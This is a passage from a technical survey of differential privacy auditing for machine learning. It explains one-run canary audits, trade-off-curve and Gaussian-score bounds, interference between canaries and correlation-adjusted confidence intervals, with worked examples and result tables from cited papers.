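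Anyone with the code could have found the error with much less work, by checking a single batch and without any statistics. Let s be the most that one example can change the batch gradient, which determines how much noise is needed. The gradient of a batch of B examples can then be no longer than B · s. With the published settings of C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0.01 and B = 4,096, the code used s = C₁C₂/B, or about 0.0000024. This implies a maximum length of 0.01, but the actual gradients were longer. With the correct value, s = 0.01, the maximum is about 41 and the gradients are within it. The correct value also requires far more noise, which reduced the model's accuracy considerably, so much of the method's apparent advantage came from the missing noise.

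*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues for looking inside the code. It says that most auditing tools test software only by its inputs and outputs, which works poorly for modern systems that chain many different components together. The paper proposes "grey-box" audits, which use some knowledge of the internals, as a debugger that programmers run during development. This seems clearly right for a developer's own staff, who have no good reason to limit themselves to black-box tests, but an outside auditor may have no alternative.

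The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final guidance on such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025, after a draft in December 2023. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Without common standards, a customer has difficulty judging that promise. The guidelines are meant for practitioners of all backgrounds. Near and colleagues arrange the factors that a buyer should consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe "privacy hazards", the common mistakes people make when turning the mathematics into working systems. Near and Darais know these hazards at first hand because they also helped develop backpropagation clipping.

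## Getting a privacy bound from one training run

A multi-run audit has to train many models because each model gives only one observation of one canary. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, put many canaries into a single model and count each as a separate trial. Earlier researchers who tried this had to assume that the trials were independent, which is not true when every result comes from the same model. Steinke and colleagues proved a bound that does not need this assumption.

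### The guessing game

The audit begins before training and goes like this:

1. The auditor picks m canaries. The developer may also have ordinary training examples, and these always go into the training data.
2. The auditor flips a fair coin for each canary. Heads puts the canary into the training data and tails keeps it out.
3. The developer trains one model on the resulting dataset.
4. The auditor gives each canary a score, which should be higher for members. With black-box access, the score is minus the model's loss on the canary. An auditor who sees every training step can instead add up how far the updates moved the model along the canary's gradient.
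5. The auditor guesses "member" for the canaries with the highest scores and "non-member" for those with the lowest, and abstains on the rest.
6. The auditor compares the guesses with the coins and counts how many of the r guesses were right.

### Why random inclusion makes the test valid

Let δ = 0 for now. Take one canary, and suppose that the auditor even knows how the coins fell for all the canaries before it on the list. Let P₁ be the probability that training produces the observed output if this canary is in the data, and P₀ the probability if it is not. The coin was fair, so Bayes' rule gives

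Pr[member | output] = P₁/(P₁ + P₀) = 1/(1 + P₀/P₁).

The two cases differ only in this one canary, so differential privacy requires P₀/P₁ to be at least e^(−ε). A "member" or "non-member" guess is therefore right with probability at most p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

This argument holds only if the coins are fair and independent. Suppose instead that all the members were news articles from 2022 and all the non-members were news articles from 2025. An auditor could then guess every membership correctly from the dates, without looking at the model, and would report a large ε even for a model that leaks nothing. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) calls random assignment the key assumption behind both one-run and multi-run audits.

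The coins also spare the auditor from paying for a change of m records at once. Two sequences of coin flips can differ in every canary, and differential privacy allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e^(mε) when m records change. With 1,000 canaries and ε = 1, that factor is e^1000, which rules out nothing. The proof avoids this by taking the canaries one at a time. Whatever happened with the earlier canaries, the next guess is right with probability at most p, and that step compares only datasets that differ in one record. Two guesses are then both right with probability at most p², three with probability at most p³, and so on. For the number of correct guesses W among r, this leads to

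Pr[W ≥ v] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v].

An auditor of an ε-private algorithm can do no better than someone who tosses r biased coins that each come up "right" with probability p. The scores may be correlated in any way, because the proof relies only on independent coin tosses having decided which examples were included in training.

Nobody can improve this inequality without further assumptions, because randomised response attains it exactly. This old survey technique reports each membership truthfully with probability p and falsely otherwise.

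### Two worked examples

The bound on ε is the value at which a result as good as the observed one would have a 5% probability. Suppose that there are 1,000 canaries, the auditor guesses on all of them, and 900 guesses are right. A success rate of exactly 90% would correspond to ε = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, but some of the successes may be luck. A binomial count reaches 900 or more with 5% probability when p = 0.883, so

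ε ≥ ln(0.883/0.117) ≈ 2.02.

Now suppose that the auditor guesses only on the 100 canaries with the most extreme scores and gets 98 right. The 5% point is then p = 0.938, and

ε ≥ ln(0.938/0.062) ≈ 2.72.

The second auditor makes a tenth as many guesses but gets a higher bound. Most canaries have middling scores, and guesses about them are only a little better than chance, so leaving them out raises the success rate enough to outweigh the smaller sample. This stops working when the sample becomes too small, since even ten correct guesses out of ten give a bound of only 1.05.

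Steinke and colleagues give a larger example in which the true ε is known. An algorithm releases +1 for each member and −1 for each non-member, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2 to each number. This is μ = 1 in the Gaussian definition, or ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An auditor who guessed on all 100,000 canaries would be right 69% of the time and get a bound on ε of about 0.8. The best choice is to guess on 1,510 canaries, of which 1,439 guesses are right. This raises the bound to 2.675, which is still well below the true value even with a perfect attack and 100,000 canaries.

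### What δ adds

Much of that shortfall comes from δ. When δ is above zero, a private algorithm may occasionally reveal a canary's membership outright. The proof bounds the probability of this failure by 2δ for each canary, so the expected number of failures is at most 2mδ. But the definition of privacy does not restrict how the failures are spread over training runs. An algorithm could reveal i canaries together with probability 2mδ/i and none outright in all other runs. The auditor has only one run and cannot tell whether these failures occurred in it.

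The theorem therefore adds a correction to the binomial probability. The correction is the largest value, over all i, of 2mδ/i times the probability that the ordinary guesses fall short of the observed count by at most i.

This correction hardly matters in small audits. If the 98 correct guesses out of 100 came from an audit with 1,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound falls from 2.72 to 2.71. With 100,000 canaries and the same δ, the expected number of failures can be as high as 2, and they could all be among the few canaries on which the auditor guessed. Abstaining then has a serious drawback, because the correction grows with all m canaries while the evidence comes only from the r guesses.

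Steinke and colleagues use the word "pathological" for algorithms whose privacy failures all happen together. Nobody expects DP-SGD to behave this way, but they see no obvious general way to rule it out. Later methods get higher bounds by assuming more about the algorithm.

### The highest bound an audit can report

As in a multi-run audit, the bound has a ceiling even if every guess is right. The 5% point is then where p^r = 0.05. For 2,000 canaries and no abstentions,

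p = 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.9985, so ε ≥ ln(0.9985/0.0015) ≈ 6.5.

With δ = 10⁻⁵, the largest lower bound on ε that an audit with 2,000 canaries can establish falls slightly, to about 6.45. Such an audit therefore cannot refute a developer's claim of ε = 8, however badly the code leaks.

A better formula would not help without stronger assumptions about the algorithm. Randomised response with ε = 8 is 8-private, yet it gets all 2,000 memberships right in 51% of runs. An auditor who treated a perfect record as proof of a privacy violation would be wrong about this algorithm in about half of runs.

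The ceiling is about ln r − 1.1 for r guesses, so abstaining lowers it. It is 3.5 for 100 guesses, 5.8 for 1,000 and 7.4 for 5,000. To exceed 8, an auditor needs about 9,000 guesses, all correct. An auditor who plans to guess on only 100 canaries can never refute a claim of ε = 4, so the ceiling is worth calculating before anyone trains a model.

### Choosing the number of guesses

The auditor has to decide how many guesses to make, and this decision can invalidate the result. When δ = 0, the inequality holds for any given set of guesses, so the auditor may look at the scores before deciding, as long as the decision does not use the coins. Steinke and colleagues prove a version for δ > 0 that requires some extra correct guesses.

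In their experiments, however, they calculated the bound for several numbers of guesses and reported the highest, so their choice of number depended on the coins. They acknowledge that this lowers the true confidence level. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error among the attempts, but this can lower the bound considerably. An auditor who tries 100 different numbers of guesses needs 99.95% confidence for each, and 98 correct guesses out of 100 then give a bound of 2.04 instead of 2.72.

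*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of picking the best threshold after seeing an audit's results. In simulated multi-run audits of a Gaussian algorithm with a known μ, the supposed 95% lower bound exceeded the true value in up to 19.4% of audits. The paper also reruns Annamalai and De Cristofaro's last-layer experiment, where the best valid method lowered the bound from 9.14 to 8.06 at a claimed ε of 10.

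For one-run audits, a valid alternative is to choose the number of guesses on a random half of the canaries and calculate the bound on the other half. The table shows the effect of this split on two white-box audits that Dorseuil and colleagues repeated on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries, averaged over 16 repetitions. One audit uses the theorem above, and the other uses the analysis in *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025), which the section on trade-off curves below explains.

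| Claimed ε | Steinke and colleagues, best of several | Steinke and colleagues, split canaries | Mahloujifar and colleagues, best of several | Mahloujifar and colleagues, split canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 1.44 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 1.65 | 2.69 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 5.18 | 4.39 |

This valid procedure reduces the reported leakage at ε = 1 by about two-fifths. Bias accounts for only part of that difference, because splitting the canaries leaves fewer for computing the bound, and Dorseuil and colleagues found that all the valid methods they tried were more cautious than necessary.

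### What the original audit found

Steinke and colleagues' own white-box audit added 5,000 canaries to CIFAR-10 training and gave bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 at claimed ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each canary was a gradient, rather than an image, with a single non-zero coordinate that no other canary used, so the auditor had to change the training code and see every update. More canaries gave higher bounds, with diminishing returns, and adding ordinary training examples made no difference.

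With black-box access, the canaries were real images, some with wrong labels, and the score was the loss. Steinke and colleagues first made every training example a canary and compared audits with 500, 1,000 and 10,000 of them. The bound did not rise steadily with the number of canaries. They suggest that with few canaries, there are too few guesses for a confident bound, while with many, the model lacks the capacity to memorise them all.

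Steinke and colleagues then added 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary examples to the training data, and the bounds fell sharply. This is a serious problem for auditing useful models, which need plenty of ordinary data. They leave open whether such models leak less to a black-box observer or whether their attack was too weak to find the leak.

Researchers have since worked on both halves of the method: the step from guesses to a bound, and the scores behind the guesses.

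### Using the whole trade-off curve

The one-run theorem has to hold for every algorithm that an (ε, δ) pair permits. Mahloujifar and colleagues test a complete trade-off curve instead. The auditor starts with a hypothesis, such as "this training satisfies the curve for μ = 1", and asks how likely the observed number of correct guesses would be if the hypothesis were true.

The calculation works by contradiction. Suppose the auditor got c guesses right, and assume that under the curve the chance of doing at least that well is above 5%. In any run with c right guesses, flipping the coin of one canary that the auditor guessed correctly would make the same output count as c − 1 right guesses. The curve limits how much rarer that output can become when one record changes, so c − 1 right guesses must also have at least a certain probability. That in turn sets a minimum probability for c − 2, and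 so on down to zero. If these minimums add up to more than 1, the assumption was false. The chance of c or more right guesses is then at most 5% under the curve, and the auditor rejects the curve.

In simulations of a Gaussian algorithm with a perfect attack and 100,000 canaries, Mahloujifar and colleagues' analysis gave a lower bound of 3.61 when the true ε was 4.37, while Steinke and colleagues' earlier theorem gave 2.61. At a true ε of 9.99, the bounds were 8.16 and 4.99. Adding too many canaries weakens the older bound, because its δ correction grows with the number of canaries, but the newer bound keeps improving. Mahloujifar and colleagues also applied the older theorem at 60 values of δ along the privacy curve, but this raised its bound only from 2.61 to 2.71.

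The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on where the curve came from. If the developer has documented the noise, sampling rate and number of steps, these settings determine a curve, and rejecting that curve refutes the claim. To turn the result into a lower bound on ε, the auditor has to assume the shape of the real curve. When the auditor sees only the final model, the assumed shape is plausible but unproven.

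Two other papers also report gains from trade-off curves. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin flip as a bit sent through a noisy channel and gets higher bounds for DP-SGD than earlier one-run work. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports bounds close to the true values for several private algorithms. But according to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), bounds from one-run audits that make no such assumptions seem to stay below the true ε for some algorithms however many canaries are used, partly because the canaries mask one another.

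### Adding up scores instead of guesses

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the scores themselves, as Kim and colleagues do with losses in multi-run audits. Their white-box method uses the same single-coordinate gradients as canaries. At every step, the auditor reads the noisy update at the canary's coordinate, which includes a signal of size C whenever the canary is in the batch.

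The score is the sum of the readings over T steps, divided by √T. A sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian, so members' and non-members' scores each form an approximate bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one reading and q is the probability that a batch includes the canary, non-members' scores have mean 0 and variance σ², and members' scores have mean √T · qC and variance σ² + q(1 − q)C².

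With the paper's settings of T = 2,500, q = 0.0819, C = 1 and σ ≈ 2.62, the two means are 4.1 apart, or about 1.56 standard deviations. A threshold halfway between them would classify 78% of canaries correctly. If the auditor guessed on every canary, that success rate would support an ε of only about 1.3. Agrawal and colleagues instead use all the scores to estimate the two means and the two standard deviations. They draw a 95% confidence region around these four estimates and report the lowest ε implied by any pair of bell curves in the region.

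They compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 training with a claimed ε of 8, first with correct code and then with three planted faults.

| Training code | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Sampling rate twice the stated one | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |
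| Noise set for half the clipping limit | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |

An auditor reports a violation when the bound is above 8. Steinke and colleagues' guess-counting audit missed all three faults, even when the true ε was almost three times the claim. Mahloujifar and colleagues' analysis detected two, and the Gaussian method detected all three.

The Gaussian method's 95% confidence holds only if the scores follow two bell curves. This requires the ordinary examples to contribute nothing at the canary's coordinate and the canary's gradient to have full length at every step. Agrawal and colleagues compared real scores with simulated ones and found that they matched except in the extreme tails, where there were few observations. But ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ depends on those tails, and 5,000 canaries are too few to check them. The confidence region used for the reported figures is also only approximate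 for a finite number of canaries. The paper describes a stricter region, which gives smaller bounds.

None of this carries over directly to black-box audits. There, the auditor has one loss per canary instead of a sum of 2,500 noisy readings, so there is no comparable reason to expect bell curves.

### Better scores for black-box audits

A black-box auditor can still improve the scores. A canary's loss depends on how difficult it is as well as on whether the model trained on it, so ranking canaries by loss can mislead. A model may have a lower loss on a clear photograph of a car it never trained on than on a blurred photograph of a frog it did train on. Auditors who can train many models can learn how hard each canary is, but Steinke and colleagues did not see an obvious way to do this with one model.

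Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, train a second network to estimate how difficult each image is, using images that the audited model was not trained on. For each image, the network predicts the mean and standard deviation of the audited model's score, which here measures how strongly the model favours the correct label over the others. The auditor then compares a canary's actual score with the distribution predicted for a similar non-member. If the score falls in the top 1% of that distribution, the canary was probably a member, whether the image is easy or hard. The method needs no extra runs of private training, but the auditor must have spare images of the same kind, of which Liu and colleagues used 10,000 or 20,000.

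They tested it on CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD and averaged the results over five runs. Each figure below is the higher of two bounds, one from Steinke and colleagues' theorem and the other from Mahloujifar and colleagues' analysis.

| Training data | Ranking by loss | Ranking adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 canaries and 45,000 ordinary examples | 0.208 | 0.253 |
| 5,000 canaries only | 0.237 | 0.364 |
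| 20,000 canaries only | 0.098 | 0.268 |

These numbers are low enough that picking the best result could account for a noticeable part of them. Liu and colleagues tried every multiple of ten as the number of guesses, kept the highest bound, and then took the better of the two analyses, without correcting for this selection. They treated both rankings the same way, so the improvement is more believable than the bounds.

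Liu and colleagues' results also cast doubt on how much the trade-off curve helps a black-box auditor. Mahloujifar and colleagues had reported tighter black-box bounds than Steinke and colleagues when all 1,000 training examples were canaries, but Liu and colleagues found that neither analysis was consistently better. In the realistic case with 45,000 ordinary examples, adjusting for difficulty raised the bound given by Steinke and colleagues' theorem from 0.159 to 0.210 but lowered the trade-off-curve bound from 0.147 to 0.134.

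Using more canaries did not reliably help either. With 5,000 training examples and ranking by loss, the bound was 0.237 when all of them were canaries and 0.393 when only half were. With 20,000 examples, the corresponding bounds were 0.098 and 0.204.

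## How audit examples interfere with one another

The one-run theorem guarantees that an audit's bound will rarely exceed the true ε, but not that it will come close, even if the auditor guesses as well as possible and has unlimited canaries. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett prove that, for any algorithm, a multi-run auditor who chooses the right datasets gets a bound that approaches the true ε as the number of runs grows. They also prove that for some algorithms, no choice of canaries lets a one-run auditor's bound approach the true ε. The proofs assume δ = 0, so the δ correction plays no part in these results.

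### Three leaks that one run can miss

In their version of the audit, each coin decides which of two records goes into the dataset, but the results also apply to canaries that the auditor includes or withholds. They give three examples of algorithms that have no finite ε, yet even the best one-run auditor does little better than chance against them.

Name and Shame picks one record at random and publishes it. With 1,000 canaries, the output reveals the result of one coin flip and gives no information about the other 999. An auditor who guesses all 1,000 is right 50.05% of the time on average. If the auditor guesses only the revealed one, the result is a single correct guess, which is no evidence of a leak because a coin toss would be right half the time.

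The All or Nothing algorithm publishes the whole dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. An auditor's guesses can have an average accuracy of at most 1/2 + p/2, or 50.5% when p is 1%. At that p, about 99 in 100 audits that run the algorithm once find no leak, and in the remaining one every guess is right. Any audit that runs the algorithm only a few times will probably miss the leak too.

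XOR outputs a single bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose three canaries, A, B and C, are each either a member (1) or a non-member (0), with all eight combinations equally likely.

| Output | Possible values of A, B, C | Combinations with A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100, 111 | 2 of 4 |

Whatever the output, A, B and C are each members in exactly half of the combinations consistent with it. But if the auditor knows that B = 1 and C = 0, an output of 1 means that A must be 0. Changing any one bit changes the output, so the algorithm gives no protection against someone who knows the other records, which differential privacy is meant to provide. The one-run auditor has to guess each canary without knowing the others, so it cannot detect the leak.

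Keinan and colleagues call this last problem interference, a term from the work of Xiang, Wang and Wang described below. It matters most for DP-SGD because each training step sums the gradients of many examples.

### Which algorithms one run can measure

A canary is fully exposed if the output is e^ε times as likely when its coin falls one way as when it falls the other, averaged over all the other coins. Keinan and colleagues prove that a one-run audit can approach the true ε if and only if the number of almost fully exposed canaries grows without limit as the auditor adds canaries. These may be a small fraction of the total, because the auditor can abstain on the rest.

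Algorithms that treat each record separately meet this condition. Suppose each person's value is +1 or −1, and the algorithm adds Laplace noise to each value to give ε = 2. An auditor who guesses everyone's value is right 81.6% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of only 1.49, however many people there are. The most revealing outputs, about 57% of them, are above 1 or below −1. An auditor who guesses only on those is right 88.1% of the time, which corresponds to the full ε of 2.

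An algorithm that publishes only a total fails the condition. An exact count of the members among 1,000 canaries has no finite ε, since anyone who knows 999 of the memberships can work out the last one by subtraction. But a one-run auditor who sees only the count guesses correctly at most 51.6% of the time. Skipping some canaries does not help, because the count gives the same evidence about each one.

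### Sharing coordinates in DP-SGD

Steinke and colleagues' white-box audit avoids interference by giving each canary gradient its own coordinate, so there can be no more canaries than model parameters. Keinan and colleagues tested whether several canaries could share a coordinate. They simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates, 100 steps, a sampling rate of one in ten and a true ε of 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The auditor always made 100 guesses, half "member" and half "non-member". Over 200 simulations, the average lower bound on ε was 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight.

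A simplified case without noise shows why sharing can help. Suppose the auditor sees an exact count of the included canaries in each group of eight. Most counts are close to four, so the auditor learns little from them. But in one group out of 128, on average, all eight coins fall the same way, and the auditor learns every canary's membership from the count. With 1,000 such groups, the auditor can expect to be certain about roughly 60 canaries. With groups of 20, the chance falls to one in 524,288 per group, and the auditor would probably find no such group. For exact counts, Keinan and colleagues prove that the audit can approach the true ε only if the group size grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of canaries.

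Interference cannot be the main reason for the low bounds in this simulation, because the bound was only a quarter of the true ε even with one canary per coordinate, when there was no interference. Much of the shortfall is probably because Gaussian noise seldom produces the most revealing outputs. Using only 100 guesses also leaves considerable statistical uncertainty.

### Guessing with earlier coins revealed

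The auditor tossed the coins, so it could look up all the other memberships when guessing each canary. This would remove interference completely but make the resulting bound invalid. Keinan and colleagues show this with an algorithm that calculates the XOR of all the membership bits and reports it truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% when ε = 1. An auditor who knows all the other bits guesses each canary's bit from the reported value, so the guesses are either all right or all wrong. With 1,000 canaries, 73% of audits would therefore report a bound of 5.8 for an algorithm whose ε is 1.

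In their valid alternative, the auditor learns each coin only after guessing or abstaining on that canary. The auditor can choose the order of the canaries and use the revealed coins for later guesses. The proof of the one-run theorem needs only small changes, because it already limits each guess's chance of success when the earlier coins are known.

Letting the auditor see earlier coin flips before making later guesses makes a large difference for some algorithms. Suppose an algorithm publishes the XOR of the two coin flips for each pair of canaries. An ordinary one-run auditor can do no better than chance. An adaptive auditor abstains on the first canary in each pair, sees its coin flip and then guesses the second correctly every time. With 1,000 canaries, that gives 500 correct guesses and a bound of 5.1. If the algorithm instead publishes a single XOR of all 1,000 coin flips, seeing earlier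 flips helps only with the last guess, and the auditor still cannot report a useful bound.

Exact counts also become more informative. In a group of ten, the adaptive auditor can be certain about two canaries on average, compared with about 0.02 for the ordinary auditor. (The paper gives 0.002 for the ordinary auditor, but that is the chance that all ten coins agree, not the expected number of canaries.)

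Keinan and colleagues compared the two methods on a single step of DP-SGD that used the whole dataset, again with a true ε of 2. The ordinary bound fell once there were more than five canaries per coordinate, while the adaptive bound kept rising. They left full training runs to future work. A black-box auditor would also need to know how one canary changes the model's loss on another, which is much harder to calculate than a sum.

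### An audit as a noisy channel

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, by Xiang, Wang and Wang, describes the same problem in terms of information theory. Each coin toss is a bit that the auditor sends, the private algorithm is a noisy channel, and each guess is the bit received. Privacy sets a minimum error rate for each bit. Under Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1, for example, any method of guessing must be wrong at least 31% of the time. An auditor who observes a significantly lower error rate can reject the claimed μ.

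According to the paper, interference weakens this test partly by raising the error rate, because a guess that depends on other canaries' bits carries less information about its own canary's bit. In the extreme case, the output is the XOR of bits A, B and C, which carries no information about A on its own but reveals A completely to someone who knows B and C.

Interference can also make the observed error rate less reliable, because the guesses tend to be wrong together. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and the errors on any two have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of the observed error rate is then about 11 times as large as it would be if the guesses were independent, so the estimate is only as precise as one from about 91 independent guesses.

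The paper concludes that a one-run audit with n canaries is possible only if the algorithm uses at least n independent sources of noise and n is large enough for the average error rate to be stable. Its example is the Gaussian mechanism, which sums d-dimensional vectors and adds independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate of the sum.

If d is at least n, each canary can have its own coordinate. The vector for canary 7 is 1 in coordinate 7 and 0 elsewhere, and the auditor guesses "member" if the published value in coordinate 7 is above 0.5. The other canaries don't affect that guess. In simulations with d = n, the bounds came very close to the true values.

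Now suppose that 1,000 canaries share ten coordinates, 100 to each, and that the noise has standard deviation 1. A member canary still adds 1 to its coordinate, but the number of members among the other 99 also varies, with a standard deviation of about 5. If the auditor does not know those memberships, this variation acts as additional noise and cuts the accuracy from 69% to about 54%. The auditor also has only one number per coordinate, so all 100 canaries in it must receive the same guess, and the audit has ten independent observations instead of 1,000.

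*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* calls avoiding interference an "unquestioned design principle", but the simulations of Keinan and colleagues contradict that principle. The two papers assume different auditors. In the first, the auditor guesses every bit, so interference can only do harm. In the simulations, the auditor makes 100 guesses regardless of the number of canaries, so a larger pool offers more extreme readings to choose from. If an auditor can abstain, it may be reasonable to accept a little interference in order to use many more canaries.

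Steinke and colleagues' theorem allows any correlation between guesses, but the formula in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* assumes that errors in the guesses are independent. This is reasonable when each canary has its own coordinate. A black-box auditor cannot give each canary its own coordinate, because every loss depends on all the parameters. The bound may then not hold at the stated confidence.

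### Similar images and ranked scores

Liu and Xiong distinguish two ways that one canary can affect the auditor's guess about another in a black-box audit. Canaries affect one another during training, and their scores affect one another again when the auditor ranks them.

The training effect comes from what the canaries have in common. A model that trains on many photographs of cars learns what cars look like, so it can fit each photograph with less memorisation. It also has a fairly low loss on photographs of cars that were not in its training data, so members and non-members have similar losses. Ordinary training examples that resemble the canaries have the same effect.

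Liu and Xiong measured how the bound changed when they increased the number of canaries, m, from 2,000 to 10,000. The canaries were ordinary, correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes instead of ten) and GTSRB (a set of traffic signs). The models were a convolutional neural network (CNN) and two sizes of vision transformer (ViT). The figures below are for training without privacy noise, so the true ε is infinite. Increasing m raised the highest bound the audit could report from 6.45 to 7.83.

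| Images | Model | Bound at m = 2,000 | Bound at m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN | 1.631 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 0.948 | 0.510 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Base | 0.016 | 0.327 |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN | 4.507 | 6.601 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-Small | 4.701 | 6.242 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-Base | 1.263 | 1.755 |
| GTSRB | CNN | 1.986 | 0.368 |
| GTSRB | ViT-Small | 0.479 | 3.534 |
| GTSRB | ViT-Base | 1.189 | 0.259 |

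The problem is clearest in the CNN trained on CIFAR-10, where using five times as many canaries reduced the bound by more than three-quarters, even though the model was trained without privacy protection. A bound of 0.361 from such an audit is therefore no evidence that a model is private.

In the other rows, three bounds fell and five rose. All three CIFAR-100 bounds rose, which fits the explanation based on similar images. With 10,000 canaries, of which about half are members, a CIFAR-10 model trains on about 500 images per class and a CIFAR-100 model on about 50. The individual figures also look unstable. For ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 canaries, the bound was 0.153 at a claimed ε of 8 but 0.016 without privacy noise, even though leakage should be greater without noise.

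The comparison also does not separate interference from the effect of dataset size. Every training example was a canary, so increasing m from 2,000 to 10,000 made the training set five times as large, and models usually memorise less of a larger dataset. Results for mislabelled images provide a partial check, because canaries with random labels have less in common. For the CNN on CIFAR-10 without privacy noise, the bound from mislabelled canaries fell by only a third, from 1.730 to 1.168. At a claimed ε of 8, however, it fell from 1.219 to 0.465.

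Liu and Xiong obtained cleaner evidence from artificial data. They generated each example by adding random noise, specific to that example, to a component determined by its label, then trained a small network. Membership inference became more accurate when they removed the label component, so that examples with the same label had nothing in common, and also when they increased the noise. These results support the claim that shared features hide individual examples, although the data were much simpler than photographs and the training was not private.

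The ranking effect arises after training. The auditor guesses "member" for a fixed number of canaries, so whether a canary's loss falls below the cut-off depends on all the other losses, even if the canaries had no influence on one another during training. With thousands of canaries, though, adding or removing one hardly moves the cut-off, so this dependence is probably a minor problem. The larger problem is that the same cut-off applies to images of very different difficulty. Liu and Xiong address both problems by comparing each canary with an alternative version of itself.

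### Confidence intervals that adapt to correlation

An auditor who can train several hundred models can put several canaries in each, a middle option between one canary per model and all the canaries in one model. Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues (2023) do this in *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* and measure how correlated the results are.

In each trial, the auditor draws K random canaries from a fixed distribution. One model trains on the ordinary data plus all K canaries, and a second trains on the same ordinary data plus only K − 1 of them. The auditor tests the first model for all K of its canaries, which gives K observations of the true positive rate. Testing the second model for new canaries it never trained on gives observations of the false positive rate.

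The two datasets differ in one record, so the auditor can compare the results with ε. If the second model had no canaries at all, the datasets would differ in K records and the auditor would have to compare the results with Kε. Drawing the canaries at random makes them interchangeable, so one model with a missing canary can serve as the comparison for all K tests. With fixed canaries, the auditor would need a separate set of models for each one. Pillutla and colleagues prove that the differential privacy guarantee still holds when the datasets are random in this way.

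The K results from one model may be correlated, so the auditor cannot treat them as K independent trials. Let μ₁ be the probability that the test detects a given canary, and let μ₂ be the probability that it detects both of two given canaries. (These are unrelated to the μ of Gaussian differential privacy.) The variance of the fraction detected in one model is

(μ₁ − μ₂)/K + (μ₂ − μ₁²).

Suppose K = 16 and the test detects each canary 30% of the time. If the results are independent, μ₂ is 0.09 and the variance is 0.013, a sixteenth of the variance for a single canary. If the test always detects all of them or none, μ₂ is 0.30 and the variance is 0.21, so the extra canaries add no information. If μ₂ is 0.10, the variance is 0.0225, and the 16 canaries give about as much information as nine independent ones.

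The auditor estimates μ₂ from the trained models, takes an upper confidence limit for it and uses that limit to set the width of the interval for μ₁. The interval becomes much narrower only if the measured correlation is low. Pillutla and colleagues also tried intervals that use correlations among four canaries, but these added little. They recommend setting K to about the square root of the number of trials.

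The method was first tested on a Gaussian mechanism. It reached a bound of 0.67 with 1,024 trials instead of 4,096, and a bound of 0.85 with 4,096 trials instead of 65,536, a sixteenfold reduction.

The reduction in trials was smaller for models trained with DP-SGD on clothing images and shopping records. With 16 canaries per model, the method needed on average 2.3 times fewer trials than a single-canary audit when the canaries were unusual training examples, and 3.0 times fewer when they were random gradients. For each type of canary, it did better in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, model and claimed ε. Pillutla and colleagues estimated these factors by interpolating or extrapolating from audits with 1,000 single-canary trials. With a threefold reduction, an audit that took 1,000 trials would still take more than 300, and each trial trains two models.

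Narrower confidence intervals reduce uncertainty but do not remove interference. Pillutla and colleagues measured the two effects separately on the Gaussian mechanism. The other K − 1 random canaries add noise when one is tested, so with ordinary confidence intervals the bound fell as K increased. The adaptive intervals more than offset this at first, and 32 to 256 canaries worked well, but the bound declined beyond that. The correlation between canaries also fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

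Reducing the interference requires different canaries. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports higher one-run bounds from canaries chosen to be easy to detect and to interfere little with one another, although these audits are still weaker than multi-run ones.

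## Designing audit examples that interfere less

An auditor who controls only data cannot set a canary's gradient or reserve a coordinate for it, so most of the room for improvement is in the design of the canaries. Liu and Xiong require that canaries in a one-run audit be easy to detect, affect the model separately from one another, and be efficient to produce by the thousands.

Many canaries from multi-run audits meet only the first requirement. A blank image stands out among photographs, but with ten classes there are only ten ways to label it, so every canary after the tenth duplicates an earlier one. Optimising an image against several trained models is practical for one canary but takes too much computation for 5,000. The canary that Jagielski and colleagues designed to survive clipping lies along the direction in which the training inputs vary least, and a dataset has only one such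 direction.

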